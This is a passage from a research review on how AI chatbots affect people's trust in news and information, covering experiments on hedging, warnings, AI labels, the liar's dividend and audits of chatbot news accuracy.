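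People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system, scoring 2.91 on a five-point scale compared with 3.25 without hedges. A company that measures success by how often people return therefore has a reason to leave the hedges out. Microsoft includes first-person hedges in its design guidance as a way to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and asks developers to test them with users.

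Even when the AI answers included hedges, people who saw them did no better than people who searched the web without AI answers. The system was wrong half the time, so its advice was poor however it was worded. A more accurate system would have compared better.

### Why hedges fail to track reliability

Hedges would be more useful if they appeared mainly on wrong answers. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on how models express uncertainty and found several reasons why hedges often don't follow this pattern.

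One source of the problem is the text models learn from. "100%" is especially common in newspaper articles, which quote people expressing complete certainty, while "50%" is more common in books and online comments. A model that imitates such text may pick a phrase because it suits the genre, regardless of how likely the answer is to be right. Human raters add to the problem by preferring confident answers, and the review cites evidence that programs trained to predict their ratings also score hedged statements below plain ones.

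Ulmer and colleagues found that models' hedging also changed with the supposed listener, as did how well the hedging matched the accuracy of their answers. They put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models, but told them to answer in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. Across their tests, the gap between the confidence a model stated in numbers and its accuracy reached 44 percentage points.

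A well-chosen hedge can still fail because readers interpret it differently. The review cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance. Numbers are less vague, but "65% sure" can sound like the result of a calculation when it is only a rough guess.

More recent models have the same problem. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) asked whether a model's hedges have a stable meaning, even if people would use the words differently. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a statement by asking the question again several times and counting how often the new answers contradicted the statement. They then calculated the average confidence for each hedge.

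For GPT-5, these averages were off by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 when Liu and Cohan applied them to new questions from the same set, and by 0.26 on questions from a different set. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but the ranking of its phrases by confidence was only weakly correlated between sets (0.32, where 1 would mean an identical order). A user who has learned what "probably" means in a chatbot's answers about history therefore can't assume that it means the same in answers about medicine. Consistency is also an imperfect measure of reliability, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

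Ulmer and colleagues cite research showing that people who speak confidently are persuasive at first but lose credibility when listeners find out they were wrong, while trust in people who hedged holds up better. A chatbot loses credibility this way only if its users discover the error, and none of the 27 people whom GPT-3.5 misled about the cars seems to have done so.

### Warnings before a conversation

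A general warning doesn't require knowing which answers are doubtful. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested one on 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can instruct them to persuade, and that they may present information selectively. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that tried to change their mind, either GPT-4.1 on housing policy or Grok 4.5 on one of 15 political questions.

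Without a warning, people moved about 8 points on a 100-point scale towards the chatbot's side. Warnings cut the movement by 48%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 60%. The movement varied greatly by topic, and when the researchers pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was only about 2 points. In the Grok experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no detectable difference.

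The warnings didn't clearly lower trust in generative AI, which fell by 0.8 points out of 100, with an interval from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that people became more discerning. The experiments used chatbots only to persuade people, on questions with reasonable arguments on both sides. The researchers left it to later work to test whether warned people would resist a misleading argument more than an accurate one. If the warning weakened both equally, it would also make chatbots worse at correcting false beliefs.

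In the earlier experiments on conspiracy theories, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference to how much it persuaded them. This might mean that a warning weakens factual evidence less than it weakens political argument. But those experiments could have missed the difference even if the warning had halved the AI's persuasive effect.

### Fact-checks from politically slanted chatbots

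He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested whether people dismiss a correct fact-check if it comes from the other political side. They built two chatbots on GPT-5.1. One was told to express left-leaning views and searched outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC, while the other was right-leaning and searched outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Both also cited fact-checking sites where possible. In two studies, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false, before and after questioning a chatbot about each one. The 412 people in the first study used both chatbots, and the 293 in the second chose one.

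| Change in trust on a five-point scale | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot called it true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, chatbot called it false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Political differences had little effect. In the first study, people's trust in a true headline rose less when the headline favored the other side and they saw the chatbot as politically distant. The researchers found no such pattern for false headlines. When people could choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals and 64% of conservatives picked the one on their own side.

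Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, and incorrect verdicts did the reverse. The chatbots labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot, the study and whether the headline was true. Based on the first study's averages, if 90% of verdicts were right and 10% wrong, the gap in trust between true and false headlines would widen by about 1.4 points, compared with 1.7 if every verdict were right. The net benefit would be large, but a wrong verdict would still tend to mislead the reader who got it.

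When the chatbots called headlines unverifiable, trust in the false ones fell in both studies, while trust in the true ones fell by 0.63 points in the first study and rose by 0.19 in the second. In the first study, the drop for both kinds of headline looks like general scepticism, which is a concern because a chatbot may fail to verify a true story only because it is new. The studies by He and colleagues also had no control group that rated the headlines twice without a fact-check, so some of the changes may come from being asked again.

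### What may outlast the models tested

GPT-3.5, which made the mistake about the Toyota, is an old model, and a current one with web search would probably avoid that mistake. The size of the calibration gap also depends on the model. If users assume that a chatbot is right 85% of the time, they trust it too much when it is right 60% of the time and too little when it is right 95% of the time. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the gap between people and model was smallest for GPT-4o mini, the newest of the three models, although the type of question also differed. People were no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones than they were with the older models.

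The effect of length probably comes more from people than from language models. Steyvers and colleagues cite a study of peer review in which people found longer reviews more persuasive even when they contained the same information as shorter ones. People will also likely remain sensitive to tone, because they relied on it in conversation long before chatbots existed. But the next round of training could change how often chatbots hedge and whether they hedge the right answers.

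Many current products show sources, which can help readers notice errors if they open them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people opened at least one link for roughly a third of the AI answers, but said they had based their decision on reading the linked sources for about two thirds. Some had apparently read only the titles in the list of links.

Most participants in the 2023 experiments had used chatbots for a few months at most, and people who have since caught several errors may check answers more often. But He and colleagues' participants in 2026 still shifted their trust the wrong way after incorrect verdicts from GPT-5.1. More accurate models will also give users fewer errors to learn from.

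## Experiments on trust in news and other sources

According to the argument about lost cues, people may trust newspapers and other sources less merely because they know how easily AI can produce convincing content. To test this, researchers make people more aware of AI-generated content and then measure how much they trust sources that didn't produce that content.

### A quiz for newspaper readers

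The largest of these experiments took place at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected Munich daily with about 285,000 online subscribers. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) report in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* that 17,199 people took a short quiz in February and March 2025, after receiving an email or seeing a pop-up on the newspaper's website. All but 1,004 of them were subscribers.

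The researchers randomly gave each person one of two quizzes. In the AI quiz, people saw three pairs of pictures and had to say whether the left one, the right one, both or neither came from an AI system. In fact, each pair contained one real photograph and one AI-generated picture. The control group saw similar pairs of real photographs only and had to name the countries they showed. Both groups spent about four minutes on news pictures, but only the first group had a reason to think about AI.

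Readers got 28% of the answers right on the AI quiz, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, while the control group got 88%. Afterwards, the AI group was more concerned about how easily people can create and spread realistic disinformation. The increase was about 0.31 standard deviations, but only 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 6, because most readers were already close to the top. The researchers also asked how much readers trusted six sources.

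| Source | Average trust (0 to 3) | Fall after the AI quiz, in points | Fall in s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.90 | 0.019 | 0.06 |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.79 | 0.023 | 0.05 |
| *Bild* (a tabloid) | 0.79 | 0.049 | 0.06 |
| Instagram | 0.74 | 0.047 | 0.07 |
| TikTok | 0.25 | 0.020 | 0.04 |
| X | 0.24 | 0.031 | 0.06 |

Trust fell in all six sources, including the newspaper. The fall for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* was equivalent to about two in every hundred readers moving down one step on the scale. Nothing in the quiz suggested that the paper's reporting had got worse, so this is an example of what the trust claim predicts, though a very small one. Trust in the newspaper also fell by about as many points as trust in TikTok, which looks more like general scepticism than better discernment.

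Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) put the fall in trust at 0.1 s.d. in the abstract of an earlier version with the same title, about twice the figure they now give for the separate outlets. Both figures can be right, because an index combining each reader's ratings varies less from reader to reader than most single ratings do. The index falls by 0.037 points, similar to the falls in the table, but this comes to 0.09 s.d.

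The researchers could match about 6,000 participants to records of their visits to the newspaper's website. Over the next three days, the AI group made about 2.5% more visits than the control group, or roughly one extra visit per reader every nine days, which suggests that distrust did not drive readers away. The difference then shrank, and after the fifth day it was too small to distinguish from chance. Only heavy readers visited more often.

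The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. Five months after the quiz, the share of people who still subscribed was about 1.1 percentage points higher in the AI group, and about a third fewer had cancelled. (The 2025 abstract says 1.1% rather than 1.1 points, which is nearly the same because about 96% of people stayed.) The result depends on a small number of cancellations, roughly 90 in the AI group and 125 in the other. The 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.1 points, so the true gain could be much smaller. Readers' stated willingness to pay showed no clear change.

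Campante (2025), in *AI Misinformation and Trust in News*, registered trust, browsing and subscriptions as main outcomes before the quiz began, so the researchers didn't choose these measures after seeing the results. They still had some freedom in the analysis because the public registration doesn't specify the periods for counting visits or cancellations.

In February 2026, Campante and colleagues surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people to look for longer-run effects. They found no clear difference between the treatment and control groups in concern or in trust in any of the six sources. For concern, the 95% interval runs from about −0.13 to +0.09 s.d., so a lasting effect as large as the original one is very unlikely. For most of the sources, the survey was too small to rule out a lasting 0.05 s.d. fall in trust.

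The experiment provides weaker evidence about language models than about AI in general, because the quiz used pictures. Someone who can't recognise a fake photograph may not become equally doubtful about articles. The participants were also unusual, since 94% already subscribed to the paper and about half were 60 or older. Subscribers who become worried about fakes can turn to the newspaper they pay for, but people without such a source might give up on the news instead, and the experiment couldn't detect that.

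The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* also delivered the warning itself. Readers may have appreciated learning about fakes from the paper, and might have reacted differently if they had come across the same pictures on social media. The control quiz came from the paper too, so entertainment alone doesn't explain the gain, but readers' appreciation for useful advice could explain part of it.

Some of the same researchers ran a larger trial in autumn 2025, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante et al., 2025). They divided about 150,000 subscribers into three groups. One group received an email about an article on spotting fake videos, another received an email about a different article, and the third received no email. This should show whether the warning has more effect than an ordinary email from the newspaper. But the trial won't show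 whether trust fell, because its registered outcomes are browsing and subscriptions. The advice also came from the newspaper again.

### Why a less trusted newspaper can gain readers

Campante described the idea behind the quiz in an interview excerpted in beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*. If trustworthiness "becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable", he said.

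In the researchers' model, readers want accurate reports, but each outlet's reports contain some noise, measured by their variance, or how far they tend to stray from the truth. AI increases an outlet's noise by Δ, but a trustworthy outlet can filter some of this out, so its noise rises by only αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1. A newspaper that checks every picture before publication would have a low α.

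The figures below are invented for a case in which AI adds 4 units of noise and readers choose between a newspaper and a rival by how many times noisier the rival is.

| | Newspaper's noise | Rival's noise | Rival is noisier by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| After AI, newspaper filters out nothing (α = 1) | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| After AI, newspaper filters out three quarters (α = 0.25) | 2 | 8 | 4 |
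| After AI, newspaper filters out nine tenths (α = 0.1) | 1.4 | 8 | 5.7 |

The newspaper is less accurate after AI in all three cases, so readers are right to trust it less. If it filters out none of the new noise, it also loses most of its advantage over the rival and should lose readers. It gains readers only if it filters out more than three quarters of that noise. On these assumptions, a newspaper that filters only slightly better than its rivals would end up with less trust and fewer readers.

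In an extension of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on checking, and they generally spend more when misinformation rises. Trustworthy outlets can then sell more and charge higher prices. This helps the newspaper's finances, but it could leave people who won't pay with the noisier sources.

The quiz results fit this model reasonably well. Trust in the newspaper and the public broadcasters fell by less than 1% of its starting level, while trust in the other four sources fell by between 6% and 13%. These percentages are a rough guide, since a score of 2 doesn't necessarily mean twice as much trust as a score of 1. The experiment also didn't vary how well the newspaper filtered out fakes, so it can't show that filtering caused the gain. Subscribers might instead have valued the advice, or become more attached to a paper they already liked.

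If the model is right, a fall in stated trust doesn't mean people will abandon reliable sources. The earlier argument about lost cues similarly implied that known newspapers would keep most of their readers' confidence. But the extra visits came from heavy readers, who presumably needed them least. The same process could therefore make well-informed people better informed and do nothing for everyone else.

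### AI labels and suspicion of real photographs

News organisations also use AI, and some label the articles they produce with it. Readers may have good reasons to trust an outlet less when they learn how it produces its articles, so lower trust in a labelled article isn't in itself evidence that AI erodes trust in other sources. It is more worrying if readers trust accurate articles less because of the label, or suspect AI where none was used.

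Nanz, Binder and Matthes (2025), in *AI in the Newsroom*, described a fictional online news outlet to 1,261 Germans. Some read that generative AI produced its news, and others read that trained journalists did. People trusted the AI outlet less, particularly if it covered politics, and were less willing to accept advertisements from it, but their willingness to pay didn't differ. Participants judged the outlet from a description, so the experiment measured what people expect of AI journalism.

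*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people trusted articles with an AI label less, even though they judged them accurate and fair. Listing the articles' sources reduced this loss of trust. The paper also cites a study by Altay and Gilardi in which an AI label made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. People apparently took the label to mean that AI had done all the work without human supervision.

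Prajod and colleagues tested whether a fuller explanation of AI use might help. Their 34 participants read short articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. Everyone first read articles with no label. One group then saw a single line about the use of AI, while the other saw a paragraph that explained what the AI tool had done, said that a human editor had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

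| | No label | One line | Detailed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Articles whose source people checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Decisions to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The detailed label clearly lowered trust only for lifestyle articles. It clearly affected subscriptions only for articles written mostly by AI, where 4 of 18 people said they would subscribe. The study is small, and because everyone saw the unlabelled articles first, tiredness or boredom could explain some of the differences. In interviews, more people gave interest in the topic than trust as a reason for checking sources, so the increase in source-checking may not be a sign of healthy caution.

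About two thirds of the participants still preferred the detailed label. They wanted to know more about how the outlet used AI, even though knowing it seemed to make the outlet less attractive. The researchers excluded six other recruits from the analysis for not noticing or reading the label in at least one session, although they had been told to read it. Busy readers at home would presumably miss labels more often.

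Readers can also be suspicious of genuine work. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a website that publishes academics' articles. The article came with either the original agency photograph or a closely matched AI picture, with or without a line stating the picture's source. Readers then decided whether they wanted the site's newsletter and said whether they thought the picture was AI-generated.

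| Picture | Thought it was AI-generated | Wanted the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph, credited | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI picture, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI picture, labelled | 51.6% | 37.2% |

The type of picture made no clear difference to demand for the newsletter, and Adena and colleagues could rule out average effects larger than about 5.5 to 7.8 points. But nearly half the readers who saw the uncredited photograph said it was AI-generated, though many were probably guessing because they had to answer yes or no. Naming the photographer and agency reduced the share who made this mistake by only about four points, which suggests that honest outlets can't easily convince readers that their photographs are real.

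People who believed the picture was AI-generated were about 10 points less likely to want the newsletter and rated the outlet's quality lower, even when the photograph was real. This doesn't prove that suspicion caused the lower ratings, because readers who disliked the article may have been quicker to suspect the picture. The labels provide a better test because the researchers assigned them at random. Readers who identified the AI picture because of a label rated the outlet lower, but the estimate for newsletter demand was too imprecise to show whether demand also fell. The evidence that suspicion damages an outlet's reputation is therefore stronger than the evidence that it drives readers away.

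Adena and colleagues also report that AI pictures raise demand by about 10 points among readers who misjudge a picture's origin. This largely reflects the same gap between readers who think a picture is real and those who think it is AI, rather than an advantage for undisclosed AI. Readers who misjudge an AI picture think it is real, while those who misjudge a photograph think it is AI. Among readers with the same belief about a picture, its true origin made no systematic difference.

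### Dismissing true reports as fake

If people doubt genuine photographs and reports, a politician or other public figure can benefit by dismissing a true report as fake. This benefit is called the "liar's dividend." Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured it in five experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022.

Participants learned about an insensitive or embarrassing remark by one of four real politicians, two from each party. Some read the remark and others watched it on video. In four of the experiments, the politician then either gave no response or falsely claimed that the report was fake. The researchers wrote two versions of this claim. In one, the politician suggested that it is hard to know what is real any more, and in the other, the politician blamed political opponents to rally supporters.

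| Change in support for the politician | Text, four experiments combined | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to uncertainty | +0.17 s.d. | No clear change | No clear change |
| Attack on opponents | +0.21 s.d. | No clear change | +0.14 s.d. |

The gains from text were large for a single short statement. In the first experiment, about 44% of those who read the report with no response said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a false claim. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable towards the politician.

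It is less clear that the claims worked by making people doubt the report. Some participants may instead have liked a politician who fought back. In the last experiment, the researchers asked whether the politician had really made the remark. About 44% of participants shown no response believed so, compared with 36% of those shown the appeal to uncertainty and 35% of those shown the attack on opponents. Three earlier experiments with a vaguer question had found no clear change in belief.

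A plain denial may also work nearly as well. In the remaining experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared the appeal to uncertainty with a plain denial, which didn't mention misinformation, and with an apology. The appeal increased support by 0.10 s.d. more than the apology, but its advantage over the plain denial was only 0.06 s.d., which could easily be chance. The experiments therefore show that politicians can benefit from lying about a scandal, but not that public worry about fakes has made such lies more effective. Schiff and colleagues point out that the same worry could have made plain denials more effective too, and their design can't test this.

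False claims of fakery didn't clearly lower trust in the media in any of the four experiments that compared them with no response. Trust was 0.12 s.d. lower after a false claim of fakery than after an apology, but the gap was almost as large for a plain denial, at 0.09 s.d. The apology itself may have raised trust, because it confirms that journalists got the story right. Among people who saw no response, between 23% and 33% said they trusted the media, so trust had limited room to fall further.

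People may have resisted the claims about video because they find video more believable than text. The wording could also have mattered, since calling a video a deepfake implies that someone made the effort to fake it, while a written story could just be wrong. The video results are the most likely to be out of date, because the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in November 2022, and convincing fakes have since become much easier to make. Simon and Altay's doubts about how much AI helps such politicians fit the comparison with plain denials, but should be tested again with video.

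### Warnings and general scepticism

Warnings meant to protect people from AI fakes can also make them doubt true news. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues tested this on 897 Canadian adults in *Echoes of Doubt* (2025). Some watched short videos explaining how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make either political disinformation or art. The videos resembled warnings in the news and gave no concrete tips for spotting fakes. Participants then judged whether online news items were genuine or false.

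The videos made people more likely to call news false, but no better at telling true items from false ones. This is the most direct experimental support for the idea that awareness of AI can make people doubt genuine information. But the participants knew they had to look for falsehoods, which people reading the news at home are seldom asked to do.

Sources other than AI can also erode trust in information. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested six measures against misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each participant in a treatment group saw two realistic Facebook posts containing fact-checks, advice or news coverage of misinformation. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true and two false statements on a four-point scale. The American results were as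 follows.

| Measure | Fall in belief in false statements | Fall in belief in true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that emphasises who made the claim | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Fact-check that emphasises the claim itself | 0.37 | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting fake news | 0.14 | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting biased news | No clear change | 0.10 |
| News coverage of misinformation | 0.14 | 0.13 |
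| Coverage adding that misinformation is not widespread | 0.27 | 0.13 |

Only the two fact-checks clearly improved discernment. In Poland, none of the measures did, and ordinary news coverage of misinformation worsened discernment. In Hong Kong, no measure had a clear effect, possibly because participants there were younger and had more experience with corrections.

A measure can improve discernment and still do more harm than good if most of what people read is true. The first fact-check in the table lowered belief in false statements about three times as much as belief in true ones. If a given change in belief matters equally for both kinds of statement, this fact-check does more good than harm only when more than about 23% of what people read is false. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier put that share at about 5% for news. The second fact-check did better, which suggests that fact-checkers may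 avoid some side effects by concentrating on the claim, but the direct comparison found no clear difference. In Poland, only the second version lowered belief in true statements.

The results for news coverage suggest that journalists should take care when writing about AI fakes. Hoes and colleagues expected that coverage explaining how limited misinformation is would prevent needless doubt, but it lowered belief in true statements about as much as ordinary coverage did. It may have failed because it gave no figures, leaving people to overestimate the problem. In an *Author Correction* (2024), the researchers later disclosed one author's commercial affiliation and funding from Meta, which owns Facebook. Meta has an interest in how people see misinformation, but the researchers had registered their main predictions in advance and many of these failed.

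Most of the measures had no clear effect on people's trust in journalists, scientists, the government or other institutions. Belief in individual statements therefore seems to change more easily than trust in the people and organisations behind them. The effects on belief had disappeared when the researchers surveyed the American participants again a week later.

It is reassuring that a warning's effects fade if people see it only once, but many people repeatedly see news about AI fakes. The effect of each reminder might wear off before the next, or people might gradually become more doubtful of everything they read. To find out, researchers would have to warn the same people at different rates over several months and test their belief in true and false news throughout.

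## Measurements of deployed systems and of the web

Experiments test a few models on topics researchers choose. Audits test the products people use every day with many more questions, and browsing records show where people go for information when nobody has set them a task.

### News answers judged by journalists

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised one of the largest audits with the BBC, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Broadcasters from 18 countries, 22 in all, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. In total, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers.

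They judged whether an answer was accurate, whether its sources supported it, whether it separated fact from opinion, whether it added opinions to the broadcaster's reporting, and whether it gave enough context. For each criterion they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. A significant sourcing problem could be a link that didn't support the claim, or the lack of any link. Gemini did so much worse than the others on sourcing that the table also gives approximate rates without it.

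| Answers with a significant issue | All four chatbots | Without Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% | 34% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 18% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 20% |
| Context | 14% | 14% |

If minor issues are counted, 81% of answers had at least one issue. The 45% includes correct answers that had no link, so the 20% for accuracy is a better guide to how often the chatbots could have misinformed someone. Three of the chatbots made the basic error of naming Pope Francis as the current pope in late May 2025, weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. Of the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation.

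The rate also depended on the question. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

Of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's reporting, 15% misrepresented it with significant inaccuracies. Gemini, for example, answered a question about Elon Musk by presenting jokes from a Radio France comedy segment as fact and attributing them to the station. A reader who noticed the mistake might well blame Radio France, so such errors could affect trust in news organisations.

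The judges worked for broadcasters, which have a stake in the outcome because they compete with chatbots for audiences. The EBU also used the results to ask for more control over how AI companies use its members' work. The journalists didn't know which chatbot had written an answer, so they couldn't favour one company, but they had no human-written articles to rate by the same rules. Some of their objections were also much subtler than the one about the pope. A Spanish evaluator faulted ChatGPT for writing that a politician lacked "experience" when the source suggested that he lacked "preparation". Project teams checked every significant issue for evidence, but those teams also worked for the broadcasters.

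The BBC ran a similar test in December 2024, and the share of chatbot answers with a significant issue in its tests fell from 51% that year to 37% in 2025. The comparison uses 362 answers from the first round and 237 from the second. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the fall is about 6 to 22 percentage points, so some improvement is very likely. The fall in inaccurate answers, from 31% to 25%, could be chance. The first round also used paid versions of several products, which should have made the second look worse. But the second had fewer questions on fast-moving stories, which are hard for chatbots, and that should have made it look better.

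### Multiple-choice questions about the day's news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, scored answers against an answer key instead of using judges. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they collected new articles from six BBC services and had Gemini 3 Flash write 25 five-option questions per service, for a total of 2,100. Each question asked about a detail such as a date, a figure or a place. Six models with web search answered all the questions, usually within a day of the article's publication.

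Gemini 3 Flash chose the right option 95.6% of the time, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%. The six models averaged 88.1%. Gemini 3 Flash may have had a slight advantage because it wrote the questions, so its lead over Grok 4 is little evidence that it is more accurate.

The models were about 91% accurate in English, 89% to 90% in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish, and 79% in Hindi, where every model scored lowest. They wrote Hindi fluently but had trouble finding Hindi sources, and they cited English Wikipedia for Hindi questions more often than any Hindi news outlet. For example, one BBC Hindi article said Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while the English pages they found gave 10% to 12%. Suzgun and colleagues sent all their queries from servers in the United States, which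 may have made English results more likely, and BBC Hindi ran more local stories, which models handle less accurately in any language. A user in India might therefore see a smaller gap.

Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause.

| Cause of the error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found no relevant source | 38.8% |
| Found a source on the same topic with different details | 32.7% |
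| Had the right information but gave the answer in an unusable form | 9.2% |
| Overrode the evidence with its own reasoning | 8.2% |
| Misread or misapplied what it had found | 11.1% |

More than 70% of the errors therefore came from the search rather than the reading. Some of these errors wouldn't have misinformed anyone. A malformed answer is a problem only for an automatic marker, and a model that reports 10% from a respectable shipping site contradicts the BBC article but may still be right. In other cases the source covered a different period or group of people, so a reader would have got the wrong figure.

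The models did much worse when the question contained a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in each of a set of English questions and added an answer option for insufficient information. One question asked what share of a policy plan the White House had carried out "according to the Heritage Foundation", although the article's figure, 53%, came from a different organisation. Grok 4 scored 70% on the altered questions, compared with 96% on ordinary ones, and GPT-5 scored 19%, compared with 88%. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

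This is a serious weakness, because people often misremember the news. However, the test had only 100 altered questions per model, and the errors it found vary in importance. For example, a chatbot that answers 53% to the question about the policy plan gives the user the right number. It fails to correct her mistake about who calculated it, but it doesn't give her a new false belief.

### Why the rates differ

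The EBU's 45% and the 12% average error in the BBC-based test measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that chatbots became almost four times as reliable in nine months. The EBU's journalists assessed everything in an answer, while the answer key in the BBC-based test covered a single fact. If an answer contains ten statements and each has a 2% chance of being seriously wrong, 18% of answers will contain at least one serious error, although 98% of the statements are sound.

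The answer options made the later test easier as well. Suzgun and colleagues repeated one day's questions without them, and average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. Lucky guesses explain only about 3 of those 16 points. The rest is presumably because the options show a model what kind of detail to look for. Users don't supply a list of possible answers, so the lower figure is closer to their experience, at least for questions this specific.

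A third audit produced two very different rates from the same answers. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news.

| Audit | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| EBU | Any significant issue in the answer | 45% |
| EBU | Significant inaccuracy | 20% |
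| Suzgun and colleagues | Wrong choice among five options | 12% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Wrong answer without options (one day) | about 29% |
| Forum AI, election questions | At least one factual error | nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, election questions | A failure of accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

Choosing the broader definition more than doubled Forum AI's rate. The audits in the table also reveal little about progress. Among the rows on accuracy, the lowest rate and one of the highest come from the same models in the same year. The BBC's before-and-after comparison is better evidence of improvement because it kept most of the method constant.

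### Audits from the second half of 2026

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind some of the more sensitive questions about public life. But models sometimes presented old figures as current or described rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it. Someone checking whether they qualify for a benefit could easily miss such an error, because the answer would have been right last year or elsewhere in the UK.

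Full Fact (2026) had less encouraging results when it asked models about false claims already circulating online. It reported in August that several models repeated such claims, both before and after it had published a correction.

Most audits don't test what people would have found without AI, but the American broadcaster NPR did so with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had recently promoted. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true. In July they put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots rejected the falsehood about three quarters of the time.

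To compare chatbots and AI search answers with search engines, NPR counted a failure only when a user would have seen no challenge to the story. For search engines, this meant that every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than the links did, and AI search answers failed more often. A page with one good link and several bad ones passes this test, so the chatbots' advantage for a hurried reader may be larger than the comparison suggests. Among the AI search answers, Google's rejected most of the stories, while Bing's failed to reject most of those they covered.

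Google objected that such questions are rare, which is a fair point about the overall error rate, but users are also least able to spot errors on rare questions. How well a model answers them depends on what its search finds. In NPR's test, ChatGPT warned that the reported number of signatures on a petition against Taiwan's president seemed to come from Chinese state media. When NewsGuard asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about the same petition in Mandarin, it cited a Russian state outlet and repeated the claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed.

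Microsoft responded to NPR's findings by turning off AI answers for the questions where they had failed, and Google updated some of its own answers. These fixes help users, but an auditor who repeated the same questions would overestimate how much the products had improved overall.

### Do AI search answers match their sources?

Unlike chatbots, which people choose to open, Google's AI search answers (AI Overviews) appear to people who only meant to search. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 14% of all the searches and for 65% of those phrased as questions. The researchers split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. They found no support in those pages for 11% of the claims. The pages contradicted or conflicted with 4% and, in the text the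 researchers could retrieve, didn't mention the other 7%.

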